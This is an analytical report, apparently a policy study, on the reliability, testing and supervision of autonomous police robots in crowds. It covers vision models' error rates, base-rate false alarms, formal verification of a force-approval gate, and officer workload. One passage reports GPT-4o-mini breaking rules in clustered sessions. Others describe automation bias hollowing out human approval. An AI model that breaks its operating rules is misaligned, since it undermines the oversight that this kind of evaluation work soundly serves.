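The assumption of independence fails when one cause affects several stages or several robots. This makes little difference for one robot and one order, which succeeds 95% of the time if the five failures never coincide and 99% of the time if they always do. It matters much more with twenty robots. If they fail independently, on average one of them fails to carry out the order, and its neighbours may be able to cover. But if jamming is the usual cause, they tend to fail together, and the commander may lose the whole line at once.

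Failures can also cluster in time. With the full history, GPT-4o-mini committed 19 violations in five sessions of 100 commands each. Two sessions had 6 and 13 violations, and the other three had none. If the violations had been independent, at an average of 3.8 per session, only about 2% of sessions would have had none. Someone who tested the model in only one of the three clean sessions would have wrongly concluded that it always followed the rules.

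## Can a robot pick out the right people in a crowd?

A robot ordered to "detain the people throwing stones" can net the wrong person even if the order passes from login to movement without a fault. The order describes people by what they are doing, so the robot's software has to work out which people match. It must find the people in the camera image, follow each one as others pass in front, and decide whether anything a person does counts as throwing a stone. It must then keep that act linked to the same person until a robot reaches them.

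### From a camera image to one person

An early drone system, described in *Eye in the Sky* (Singh, Patil and Omkar, 2018), used one neural network to find the people in each picture and a second to mark 14 points on each body, such as elbows and knees. It joined the points into a stick figure, and a classifier used the angles between the figure's limbs to label the person as neutral or as punching, kicking, stabbing, shooting or strangling somebody.

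Singh and colleagues used 2,000 images from a small drone flying 2 to 8 metres up, with 25 young actors staging the violence. The first network found 97.2% of the people. The second placed most body points accurately but got only about 60% of wrists within five pixels of the right spot, which is a weakness when looking for someone holding a stone. Overall, the system classified 88.8% of people correctly. Accuracy was 94.1% when one person in the image was violent and 84.0% when five were. The researchers suggest that the software missed some people or misjudged their poses in more crowded images. No image contained more than ten people, and almost half of the people in the images were violent.

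The system judged single images, so it did not have to track anyone. People in a moving crowd constantly disappear behind banners and each other. Tracking software typically predicts where a person will reappear and compares clothing and build. If it picked the right person 95% of the time after each disappearance, an invented figure, it would still be following the original person only about 60% of the time after ten disappearances (0.95¹⁰). Real errors accumulate in the same way, and protesters who all dress in black remove the most useful clue. Such an error is also hard to spot afterwards, because the videos of the throw and the arrest are both genuine even though they show different people.

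A camera on a walking robot makes all this harder. In *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026) report that vision models trained on footage from fixed cameras do poorly on noisy footage from moving cameras. They worked with six American police agencies and recorded 20 patrol videos from a ground robot, in which 22 actors played out events that officers had helped choose. Nine public safety professionals then tried software that searched the videos for these events. They said it reduced their manual work, but they worried about false alarms.

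### Violence detection outside the training data

Most research on violence detection tests an easier task, which is deciding whether a short clip contains any violence. Scores can be very high. *Frugal Federated Learning for Violence Detection* (2025) tested several vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. The best, Ovis2-8B, correctly classified 95.8% of 2,000 clips without any special training. *Vi-SAFE* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes researchers at the People's Public Security University of China, describes a system that scored 88% on RWF-2000, a standard set of surveillance clips. The system first cuts out the people in each picture and then looks for violence. Its violence classifier alone scored 77%.

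Small models trained to detect violence often do much worse on footage from a different source. In *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance*, Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a lightweight model on one collection of clips and tested them on two others.

| Training collection | Accuracy on unseen clips from the same collection | Accuracy on the other two collections |
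|---|---|---|
| SCVD (city CCTV) | 99% | 63–70% |
| RWF-2000 (surveillance) | 79–83% | 66–72% |
| Real-Life Violence Situations (mixed sources) | 96–97% | 58–63% |

Half the clips in RWF-2000 are violent, so guessing would score 50%. Training on all three collections raised the best model's accuracy to 93.5% on a mixture of them, but only 82.8% on the RWF-2000 clips. A police force that buys a small model of this kind would therefore need to test it on footage from its own streets, and few forces have much footage of riots. Larger general models may work better in new places. Ovis2-8B scored 95.8% on the Real-Life Violence Situations clips without being trained on them for the task, although those clips come from YouTube and some could have been in its training data.

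The evidence on dense crowds is limited. The Crowd Violence dataset has only 246 videos, according to *Exploring Personalized Federated Learning Architectures for Violence Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2025). The standard clips also make the software's task easier, because a person has already located the fight. *FuseMamba-VD* (2025) describes each video in the RWF-2000 dataset as trimmed to the five seconds in which the fighting occurs.

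### Who attacked whom

A robot may detect a fight but still be unable to identify whom to detain. *A3Bench* (Baker, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,683 clips, most of them 4 to 8 seconds long, and about 15,000 multiple-choice questions about the act, the aggressor, the victim and the bystanders. Wrong answers often swapped the roles of people in the clip.

The best of 17 model set-ups answered 47.0% of the questions correctly. A group of 34 people, who each answered five of the questions, scored 83.5%. The models averaged 44% on questions about a single detail, such as which person was the aggressor, but 27% when they had to say who did what to whom. Ovis2.5-9B, a later model from the same family as the one that did so well at recognising fights, scored 43.2%.

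When the models made mistakes, they tended to label innocent people as aggressors. On average, they did this to 37% of victims and 32% of bystanders. Baker and colleagues think the models often treat being close to the action, or standing out, as a sign of aggression. They also asked four of the stronger models to judge whether the behaviour in a clip was socially appropriate. Most of the four correctly judged about 78% to 90% of the aggressive clips, but only about 60% or fewer of the peaceful ones.

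Six models averaged 42.5% accuracy, which rose to 45.3% when they were told to work out the roles and the direction of the attack first. GPT-5.1, the newest commercial model in the test, scored 41.3%, but much stronger models have come out since, so a current system may do better. However, a riot is harder than these clips, most of which show one attacker and one victim. The annotators also left out details they could not agree on.

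### What movement does not show

Even perfect tracking and labelling of movements would not settle every case, because whether a movement is a crime can depend on what came before it. *MAVEN* (2026) describes a video in which two men attack a man walking through an underpass with a companion. At about the third second, one of them hits him on the back of the head. They face each other and exchange words. At about the fourteenth second, the victim starts a counter-attack. He knocks the first attacker unconscious with one punch, then throws the second to the ground. A robot that came round the corner after ten seconds would see one man knock down two others. The average clip in *A3Bench* lasts 5.75 seconds, which is too short to include both the first blow and the counter-attack.

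A robot may mistake a panicked bystander for an attacker if the bystander is shoving people to escape something outside the camera's view. Intent is even harder to judge. Someone who picks up a smoking gas canister and throws it may be aiming at the police or getting it away from a child, and the arm moves in much the same way in both cases.

Journalists are at particular risk from software that treats being close to violence as a sign of guilt. A photographer moves towards the fighting while others leave, stays near it, and holds a dark object up to her face. Volunteer medics also run towards the violence and bend over people on the ground. A press card or a red cross helps only if it is clearly visible to the camera and the software has a rule for it.

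Robots can also misinterpret objects. Colledanchise imagines police sending a drone to an abandoned building after a report of trespassers. The drone sees a woman who has shot at a man with a rifle and stuns her with a Taser, but the two were playing airsoft, a game with toy guns. The drone correctly detected a gun-shaped object and a person firing it, and failed only to recognize that it was a game.

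Picking people out by what they say is no easier. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026), researchers had software tag threats in the speech of violent videos, mostly from films, web videos and news. With a definition of "threat" that included giving orders, it tagged 715 lines, many of them ordinary commands. When the researchers limited the definition to threats of violence, the number fell to 129. If a commander orders robots to detain "anyone making threats", whom they detain could therefore depend heavily on a definition she has never read. The researchers also told a vision-language model to mention weapons and other dangers only if it saw them. It ended 91% of its descriptions by stating that there were none, sometimes just after describing a gun. Rewording the instruction largely fixed this.

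### False alarms in a crowd of 5,000

Suppose 50 people in a crowd of 5,000 are violent, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It flags 45 violent people and 99 peaceful ones (2% of 4,950). Fewer than a third of the 144 people flagged are violent, even though both error rates seem low. Ignoring how few people in the crowd are violent when judging the detector's accuracy is called the base-rate fallacy. In *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, Adensamer and Klausner (2021) warn of this fallacy in police matching systems generally.

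The same detector would look very accurate in a typical test. If half the people in the test were violent, as half the clips in RWF-2000 are, about 98% of those it flagged would be violent. Its alerts would also be more reliable in a more violent crowd. With 500 violent people among the 5,000, it would flag 450 of them and 90 nonviolent people, so 83% of its alerts would be right.

For 90% of alerts to be correct in the original crowd, the 45 correct ones could come with only five false ones. Five out of 4,950 is about 0.1%, so the detector would have to make a twentieth as many false alarms. In general, if *b* is the violent share of the crowd, *t* the share of violent people the detector catches and *p* the proportion of alerts that should be right, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is

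*f* = *t* × *b* × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × (1 − *b*)).

This rate has to hold for the whole operation. A robot's camera scans the same people repeatedly, and each scan is another chance of a mistake. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per scan and 60 independent scans, the software would wrongly flag almost 6% of the peaceful people, or nearly 290 of them. Real scans are not independent, so the total would probably be lower. Designers can also require several alerts in a row before the robot acts. That filters out brief errors but does little when an umbrella looks like a club from every angle.

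Measured error rates can be far higher than 2%. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) asked four fairly small vision-language models whether single frames from crime videos showed a given crime, and checked the answers by hand on 5,909 frames. The last two columns below apply the models' rates to the crowd of 5,000.

| Model | Crime frames caught | Other frames wrongly flagged | Violent people flagged, of 50 | Peaceful people flagged, of 4,950 |
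|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% | 13 | 319 |
| LLaVA | 41% | 18% | 20 | 882 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% | 39 | 2,721 |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% | 47 | 4,057 |

The last two columns are only an illustration, because a frame is not the same as a person and newer models should do better. But the trade-off is real, because the models that caught more crime also raised more false alarms. Cavasin and colleagues built their system to choose frames for an investigator to review, where a false alarm wastes a few seconds. A false alarm does much more harm if it releases a net.

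Qwen2.5-VL flagged fewer than 0.1% of frames on average in 50 ordinary videos with no crime. Its 6% false alarm rate came from frames in crime videos where the crime itself was not visible. A detector may therefore raise few false alarms during weeks of trials on a calm street but many more in a riot, where peaceful people are also running and shouting.

### Recognising a listed face

Police already use live facial recognition on passing crowds, with very few false alarms. The software compares faces on camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025, or about one in 300,000. At that rate, scanning a crowd of 5,000 would produce a false alert about one time in sixty. The false alerts do not include people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed.

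Matching faces is much easier than judging conduct. The software compares a face with an earlier photograph, and the two either show the same person or do not. Software judging whether someone threw a stone with intent to injure has no such photograph to use. A match also does not show what the person is doing, and someone on a watchlist may be standing peacefully at the back. The Du Bo paper's plan to seize instigators depends on judging conduct, unless the authorities have listed the instigators beforehand.

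London's false-alert rate might not apply in a riot, where people wear masks, look down and run. Adensamer and Klausner cite a field study of police in South Wales and London (Fussey, Davies and Innes, 2020) in which the results were affected by the camera's position, the quality of the watchlist photographs, the officers' expectations and even how bored they were. Larger databases also produce more false matches. In an example with fingerprints, a matching system that fails 0.1% of the time produces around 1,000 false matches in a database of a million. Police who compared a whole crowd with a national photo database should expect many more false alerts than with a short watchlist.

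Facial recognition could still help with part of the harder task. If a camera catches a stone-thrower's face at the moment of the throw, the software can look for that face later without having to track the person through the crowd. This would still depend on judging the throw correctly.

### Comparing robots with officers

Defenders of such systems can fairly reply that police officers misidentify people too, so a robot that makes mistakes could still be an improvement. An officer in a riot may be looking through a scratched visor at people dressed alike, and may arrest the nearest one. Officers also misjudge threats. Colledanchise mentions three Swedish police officers who shot dead a disabled man carrying a toy gun, and another officer who fired at an autistic man, believing the man was holding his therapist hostage.

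People scored 83.5% in *A3Bench*, against 47.0% for the best model, but they were answering questions about a clip and faced no physical danger. Their score therefore does not show how accurately officers pick out the right people in real disorder. An equivalent figure for officers would be hard to get, because many wrongful detentions end in release and nobody records them as errors.

A fair test would give officers and software the same recordings of real disorder and the same few seconds to decide, with the share of violent people as low as in a real crowd. It would count the peaceful people each picked out and the violent people each missed. Both should be free to answer "not sure", though this can hide a weak detector. With one wording of the question, LLaVA gave an uncertain answer for 80% of the frames in *VESSI*. It wrongly flagged 14% of the frames without a visible crime and caught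 only 17% of those with one. The test would also need a group of officers working with the software's alerts, since officers tend to accept a machine's output and may not correct its mistakes.

Even if robots and officers had equal error rates, their errors would fall on different people. Adensamer and Klausner call the bias of individual people "retail" and the bias of software "wholesale". In their example, one prejudiced caseworker affects about 3,000 people a year, while the same prejudice in software that 300 caseworkers must use affects up to 900,000. Likewise, if one officer mistakes photographers for rioters, a photographer can move to another street, but if every robot runs the same software, the robots there will make the same mistake. The officer can also ask her who she works for before detaining her. A comparison of officers and robots should therefore give the robot's operator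 the same chance to ask, and count the wrongful detentions that remain after such checks.

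## What can testing show before robots are sent out?

A police force can gather evidence about a robot in four ways before relying on it in a riot. Engineers can simulate the robot and a crowd on a computer, stage exercises with people playing the crowd, or prove mathematically that a model of the software always obeys a rule. The force can also run a field trial, sending a few robots out on limited duty and recording what happens. The more realistic methods cover fewer situations. A field trial takes place in real conditions but tests only the situations that come up, whereas a proof covers every situation in a model that leaves out most of the world.

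*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) compares three of the methods on one simple task, in which a robot called BERT 2 hands an object to a person. One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed. The first mathematical model put the success rate at almost 100%. In simulation, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, mainly because the robot's hand dropped the object, a possibility left out of the mathematical model. When ten volunteers made 100 attempts with the real robot, 88 succeeded. A robot that fell short of the requirement would therefore have passed the mathematical check. The simulation overstated how often the hand drops objects, since the real hand did so only 3 times in a separate set of 100 trials.

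Webster and colleagues then corrected both models with the measured failure rates, after which the mathematical model gave 88.0% and the simulation 87.8%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had fitted both models to the same trials. The corrected simulation also revealed a new fault when the robot's control program crashed in one of 500 runs. If the real robot crashed at that rate, 100 trials with volunteers would miss the fault about 82% of the time.

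### Simulation and staged exercises

Engineers can simulate a crush, a gas cloud or a jammed radio thousands of times without hurting anybody, but the simulated people are the weak point. Aroor, Epstein and Korpan (2018) found in *MengeROS* that most tools offered either realistic crowds without robots or realistic robots without realistic crowds. Their own tool combines the two, but in two dimensions and without gestures or facial expressions. According to *Crowd against the machine* (2021), which describes a later tool, no simulation can reproduce everything a crowd might do, especially its reactions to a robot.

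Simulated protests also depend on what their designers believe about protesters. *Toward an agent based distillation approach for protesting crowd simulation* (2013) sets 20 police, armed with plastic bullets, tear gas, water cannon and guns, against 81 protesters. The designers gave each officer twice the health of a protester and assumed that a protesting crowd depends heavily on its leaders. Du Bo's plan relies on much the same assumption about leaders, and a simulation like this could not test that assumption because it is already built into the program.

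A staged exercise can show how real people react to a robot. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025), 150 men each played a school shooter for five minutes in a virtual copy of Columbine High School. Thirty of them faced no robot. Robots that raced to the shooter's predicted position and used a siren, lights and smoke reduced the number of victims by 46.6%. Pilot runs showed that players rarely noticed a robot that stayed five metres behind them, unless it made smoke. Engineers could easily have missed this without human players.

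It is less clear how closely role-players match the people they imitate. McClurg cites earlier work in which players and actual school shooters were statistically equivalent in shots fired, accuracy and number of victims. Rioters are probably harder to imitate, because volunteers have no grievance against the police and know that the exercise will end. Organisers also cannot let participants really panic, and even in virtual reality seven people dropped out because of emotional discomfort. McClurg's study also assumed that cameras always gave the robots the shooter's location, so it did not test how to find the right person.

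### Proving one rule

*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2018) concluded that testing and simulation alone do not provide enough evidence to certify an autonomous robot. Formal verification can supplement them. Its most common form is model checking, in which a program explores every state that a model of the robot can reach. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) found model checking in 130 of the 181 papers it reviewed.

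Take the rule "no force device fires without a valid human approval". Engineers first have to define its terms, which usually requires a specialist, as *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) notes. They might call an approval valid if it meets four conditions:

- It comes from an operator with the authority to give it.
- It names this robot, this device and this target.
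- It is less than ten seconds old.
- Nobody has used or withdrawn it.

They can then write the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Amir Pnueli introduced its use for specifying programs in 1977, according to *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023). The rule becomes

*G* (*fire* → *valid*).

*G* means "at every moment" and the arrow means "if, then". At every moment, if a device fires, a valid approval exists.

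Next, the engineers put a small program, the gate, between the robot's main software and the launcher. When the main software sends a request to fire, the gate checks the four conditions. Only if all four hold does it pass on the request and mark the approval as used. Four yes-or-no conditions have 16 combinations, and the gate should allow a shot in only one of them. A model checker tries all 16, along with every order in which approvals, withdrawals and restarts can occur in the model. If it finds a sequence that ends in an unapproved shot, it prints that sequence as a counter-example.

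The model checker would probably print a counterexample here. Suppose an operator approves a shot, then changes her mind and sends a withdrawal, but the congested network delays it. The gate still holds the approval, so it lets the robot fire. No software on the robot can prevent this, because the robot cannot act on a message it has not received. The engineers would have to weaken the fourth condition to "no withdrawal has reached the robot". The ten-second limit would then cap how long a cancelled approval stays usable. The proof would succeed, but for a slightly different rule, and the commander needs to know about the change.

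Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) did something similar in *Safe-ROS* for a wheeled robot meant to inspect nuclear sites. The robot had to stop immediately when it detected an obstacle within five centimetres. They model-checked a small supervising program that requests the stop. Then they used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that another component replaces every movement command with zero speed after such a request. In laboratory tests they moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped every time.

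The proof covers less than the rule requires. Their model checker could not handle explicit times, so they replaced "immediately" with "eventually". They proved that if the supervising program believes the robot is too close, it will eventually believe that the robot has stopped. They did not verify the sensors, the operating system or the software that carries messages between components. Other tools can handle time. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), for example, describes timed checks on a model of another nuclear inspection robot, which halts and waits for retrieval when the radiation dose passes a critical level.

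A proof of the approval rule would have similar gaps. It would not stop a short circuit from releasing a net, or an attacker with a stolen login from approving the release. It also would not ensure that the operator thinks before approving. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) observes that, with weapons in general, an operator who presses the button by reflex exercises little judgment over the use of force.

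Engineers could write "use only necessary force" in the same form, as *G* (*fire* → *necessary*), but they could not define *necessary* in terms of anything the robot can measure. Whether a net was necessary depends on what the person would have done without it, and on whether a warning or a minute's wait would have worked. If engineers substituted a score, such as a threat rating above 0.9 from the recognition software, the proof would succeed, but it would show only that the robot never fires at a lower rating. The software might still rate the photographer above 0.9 by mistake.

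Benjumea and colleagues accept that their method works only where engineers can state the safety property explicitly. Learned components are also difficult, and only 31 of the papers that Azaiez and colleagues reviewed applied formal methods to them. Engineers can prove that a robot obeys some limits on force, such as firing only one net per approval, releasing no gas near the underpass, or locking the launcher when the link fails. But a robot could obey all these limits and still use unnecessary force.

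### How many clean trials are enough?

Behaviour that cannot be proved has to be tested, and the number of trials limits what a run without failures can show. If a robot fails each order with probability *p*, it completes *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is rough for small *n*, so the first row below uses the exact formula.

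| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in 1,000 orders at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

Suppose a commander deploys 50 robots for a night and each receives 20 orders, or 1,000 in all. At a failure rate of 1%, she should expect about ten failures, and her chance of a night without any is about one in 23,000. The true rate may be much lower, since 1% is only an upper bound, but 300 clean trials aren't enough to show that. Even at one failure in 10,000 orders, about one such night in ten would have at least one failure.

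The required number of trials should depend on what the failure would do. Ten robots that are slow to move aside are a nuisance, but ten nets fired at the wrong people could start the riot that the police hoped to prevent. At one trial a minute, 30,000 trials take 500 hours. That is practical for the gate, because a computer can send it unapproved firing requests day and night with no crowd present, but it is far too long for exercises with volunteers.

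A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the force would need roughly 470 trials instead of 300 to claim "under 1%". The force would be tempted to call the failure a fluke and leave it out.

### Why riots break the assumptions

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials resemble the job and that their results are independent. Field trials are the only method that tests the finished robot with its real radio, in real weather and with ordinary officers, but they often fail the first assumption because police, for good reason, run them on quiet duties. Even a large count, such as the West Lake robots' 12,000 warnings, is therefore little evidence of how a robot would cope with a riot. A police force could learn more by taking robots with locked launchers to tense events and recording when they would have fired, although this wouldn't show how people react to the shot.

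The second assumption fails for identical robots, because a fault in their shared software can stop them all at once, as jamming can. Suppose the software fails whenever street lights shine through gas, which happens on one night in a hundred, and all 1,000 of that night's orders fail. The average is still ten failures a night, the same as if each order had an independent 1% chance of failing, but all the failures would fall on one night in a hundred, when the commander would have no working robots.

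Giving more orders on ordinary nights would never expose this fault. Testers would need about 300 different nights for a 95% chance of meeting the condition at least once. They would do better to create such conditions, for example by filling a yard with smoke and shining lights through it, but they can only create conditions they have thought of.

Even a correlation of 0.01 between results from the same session raises the upper bound from 0.3% to about 3.3%. A standard correction divides the 1,000 trials by 1 + 999 × 0.01, which leaves the equivalent of about 91 independent trials.

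People also adapt to robots. If protesters discover that a robot always stops half a metre from a person, two of them can pin it against a wall, and a video of the trick can reach the whole crowd in minutes. A situation that occurred once in 10,000 trials may then occur every time. Researchers on patrol robots have faced a similar problem, and McClurg cites an algorithm that randomises patrols in case an opponent has learned the pattern. Random behaviour would make a police robot harder to outwit, but also harder to test and harder for its own commander to predict.

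A software update can make a clean test record out of date. *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020), from the American standards body ASTM, assumes that a drone's design is finished before the demonstration flights begin. A police robot's design may never be finished. If its software were updated monthly, repeating 300 trials after each update would take 3,600 trials a year. If the robot uses a language model that another company hosts, its behaviour could change without the police installing anything.

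Proofs are easier to repeat because Dafny's checker runs while the programmer types. If the gate has its own processor, engineers can update the navigation software without changing the gate, so its old tests remain valid. Benjumea and colleagues recommend separate computers and sensors for this kind of safety system, although their prototype shared both with the main software.

### What existing standards test

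The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops tests for response robots, which are mostly remotely operated machines for bomb disposal, searches and other emergencies. According to NIST, the Department of Homeland Security has paid for most of this work, with substantial support from the Justice Department. The published tests in NIST's *Performance of Emergency Response Robots* measure things such as speed, stair climbing, movement across sand, maze searching, camera sharpness, battery life and radio range. None measures how a robot moves through a crowd, keeps to the limits of an order or uses force.

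In a speed test from NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2021), the operator drives the robot up and down a 24-metre line, keeping it straddled over the line. A repetition does not count if the line becomes visible beside the robot, or if anyone touches the robot or helps the operator. The usual goal is 80% reliability with 80% confidence, for which NIST requires at least 10 repetitions with no faults, 20 with one or 30 with three. Sponsors can set a stricter goal. For a bomb robot, 80% may be good enough, because the operator can often back up and try again.

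NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* explains that the tests are "not intended to surprise anybody" and that the developer's expert operators drive the robots, to show the best possible performance. This is a sensible way to compare products, and military and civilian organisations have used the tests to specify more than $60 million of robot purchases. But the tests don't show how well a robot would perform in a riot, where events would be unexpected and a tired constable would be driving.

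International safety standards do not cover police robots. ISO (2014), the international standards organisation, excludes "military or public force application robots" from its standard for personal care robots. The 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard does not apply to law enforcement either, according to the summary by ANSI, the American standards institute.

Aviation offers a closer precedent. In January 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set conditions for certifying Wing's Hummingbird, a largely automated delivery drone that weighs about 7 kilograms. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) require test flights in the worst combinations of conditions, with as many drones per pilot as the company wants to use, up to 20. The pilots must not need exceptional skill. Once a drone has begun testing, none of its flights may end in a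 crash, a loss of control or an escape from the permitted area. The drone must also have safeguards against accidentally dropping its cargo, a requirement similar to a rule against accidentally launching a net.

In comments to the FAA, a pilots' union asked for a maximum failure rate, such as one per billion flight hours, but the FAA declined to set one. A group of drone companies asked that a single failure with a known cause and a validated fix not automatically reset the accumulated hours to zero. The FAA replied that it would decide case by case and could still reset them.

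### An acceptance standard for police robots

A police force could adapt much of this. A short standard might read as follows.

| Requirement | Precedent |
|---|---|
| **Limits of use.** The robot may work only at the tasks, crowd densities and weather in which it has passed its tests. | Strong. The FAA ties approval to tested limits, including the population density below. |
| **Force.** No device fires without a valid human approval. An outside body checks the proof, and the gate survives 30,000 unapproved requests without firing. | Partial. Benjumea and colleagues proved a stopping rule, and the FAA requires safeguards against accidental cargo release. |
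| **Orders.** The robot carries out 300 orders in a row within all their limits, and the report states how many separate days and crowds they cover. | Partial. NIST counts repetitions, but usually to a much lower threshold. |
| **Worst case.** Tests include smoke, darkness, jamming and a lost link together, with ordinary operators and the full number of robots for each. | Strong for aircraft. |
| **Opponents.** A team that knows the robot's rules tries to trap, blind and provoke it. | None in NIST's published robot tests. |
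| **Fleet failure.** The police plan still works if every robot stops at once. | Weak. The FAA tests lost links and other probable failures, but not a whole police operation. |
| **Counting.** Every trial counts. After a failure, the count restarts unless an outside body agrees otherwise. | Strong. The FAA counts every flight and can reset the hours. |
| **Updates.** The force logs every software change and repeats all the tests that the change could affect. | Partial. The FAA requires makers to track software changes, and testers freeze a robot's configuration for the whole suite under NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots*. |

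A force that expects 1,000 orders in a night might well find 300 trials too few, and its lawyers might not want to put any failure rate in writing. The opponents' test would be the hardest to run fairly, because the force would be paying people to expose failures in a machine it had already decided to buy. An outside body should therefore choose the team that plays the opponents.

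## How many robots can one officer supervise?

An autonomous robot still needs a person's attention when it gets stuck, meets something new or needs permission for its next step. The rest of the time, the officer can supervise other robots. Researchers call the number of robots one person can handle this way the "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich introduced it in 2003 in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, as one of several measures of how well a robot's controls work.

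### Neglect time and interaction time

Fan-out depends on two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot performs acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with it before she can leave it alone again. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, give the formula as

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

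Suppose a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of an officer's time. While it works alone, she can spend 20 seconds on each of three others and return to the first just as its 60 seconds run out. She can therefore supervise four robots, a fan-out of 60/20 + 1 = 4. If disorder breaks out and she can leave a robot for only 20 seconds, the fan-out falls to 20/20 + 1 = 2.

But she still has four robots. If she attends to them in turn, each gets 20 seconds of attention, performs acceptably for another 20, and then performs badly for 40 until she returns. On average, two of the four are performing badly at any moment. Disorder would probably also lengthen the interactions, since a picture full of people takes longer to read. If each interaction took 40 seconds, the fan-out would be 1.5, which in practice means one robot.

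Measured values vary with the task. In a search-and-rescue experiment in *Plan or not* (2014), people worked with a remote robot while also solving puzzles. The fan-out was 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself and 1.66 when it could not, so each robot took up roughly 43% of a person's time in the first case and 60% in the second. In Olsen and Wood's simulated search task, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). They suspected that this limit depended heavily on the task, and the later study found some tasks with no such limit.

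The formula also treats each robot as a separate job. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used neglect times to predict how well teams of robots would perform, but they assumed that the robots were independent. When robots have to coordinate, the operator's effort can grow faster than the number of robots. Taranta and colleagues give the example of two vehicles pushing a box by its corners, where the operator has to keep switching between them to keep the box straight. A police line is similar, because when one robot steps back, its neighbours have to close the gap, and the officer has to coordinate this unless software does.

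Average workload figures can also make an operator's job look easier than it is. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) used trials with a single robot to estimate that ten robots learning to handle objects such as a brush or test tube would need 8.5% to 30.8% of one operator's time. The paper warns that these averages do not rule out many alerts arriving together or waiting a long time. Ten robots facing the same crowd are likely to need help at the same moment.

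### Ten seconds to approve force

Suppose one officer must approve every use of force by 30 robots, and each robot requests approval once every five minutes. She receives 30 requests in 300 seconds, which leaves ten seconds for each if she does nothing else.

In that time she has to find the robot on her map, watch what the person did and check that the robot is aiming at the same person. She has to decide whether he was throwing the gas canister at someone or away from someone, and whether he is still dangerous or already running away. She should also check who is standing behind him, whether anyone has warned him, and whether the commander's order allows force at that spot. Only then can she consider whether a net is necessary.

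Watching the video may take most of the ten seconds. An officer who watched an average *A3Bench* clip once would have about four seconds left for everything else, and the underpass fight in *MAVEN* is longer than the limit.

Requests do not arrive at even intervals either. If they arrive at random and each decision takes *s* seconds, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the officer looks at a request:

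*W* = *ρs* / (2(1 − *ρ*)),

where *ρ* is the share of her time that the decisions take up. For the 30 robots, the results are as follows.

| Time per decision | Share of the officer's time | Average wait before she looks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 50% | 2.5 seconds |
| 8 seconds | 80% | 16 seconds |
| 9 seconds | 90% | about 40 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 100% | grows without limit |

The officer cannot spend the full ten seconds on each decision, because she would never clear a backlog. At eight seconds per decision, the average request is 16 seconds old when she opens it, and someone walking at an ordinary pace has moved more than 20 metres by then. The formula also underestimates delays in a riot, because it assumes that the robots' requests are independent. If a volley of bottles makes ten robots request approval at once, the tenth request waits at least 72 seconds.

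The officer can shorten the queue only by deciding faster, and the fastest way is to accept whatever the software suggests. "Automation bias" is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to overlook a problem because the machine has not flagged it. Much of the research comes from cockpits and control rooms, so the strength of the bias in officers approving the use of nets is uncertain.

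Accurate software could encourage the habit. If 99 of every 100 requests were justified, an officer who approved them all would almost never see a reason to stop. At 360 requests an hour, she would still approve three or four unjustified uses of force each hour. With the detector from the earlier example of a crowd of 5,000, where fewer than a third of alerts were right, she would approve nearly 250 mistaken requests an hour, and in both cases the log would record human approval for every request.

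The remark about reflexive approval in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* came from a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons. The delegation added that people can also exercise judgment through automation. A police commander could do this by forbidding nets near the railings before the operation starts, so that requests to use them there never reach the officer. This would shorten the officer's queue and give the commander time to think about the rule, but it would help only in situations the commander had foreseen.

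### One commander, a hundred robots

Two American teams have had one person supervise 100 robots, although these figures seem to rule it out. Both took part in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme's final exercise was held in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Taranta and colleagues, of the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, report that one user controlled 84 drones and 90 ground vehicles. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured how hard the job was in the other team and concluded, in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, that one person can do it.

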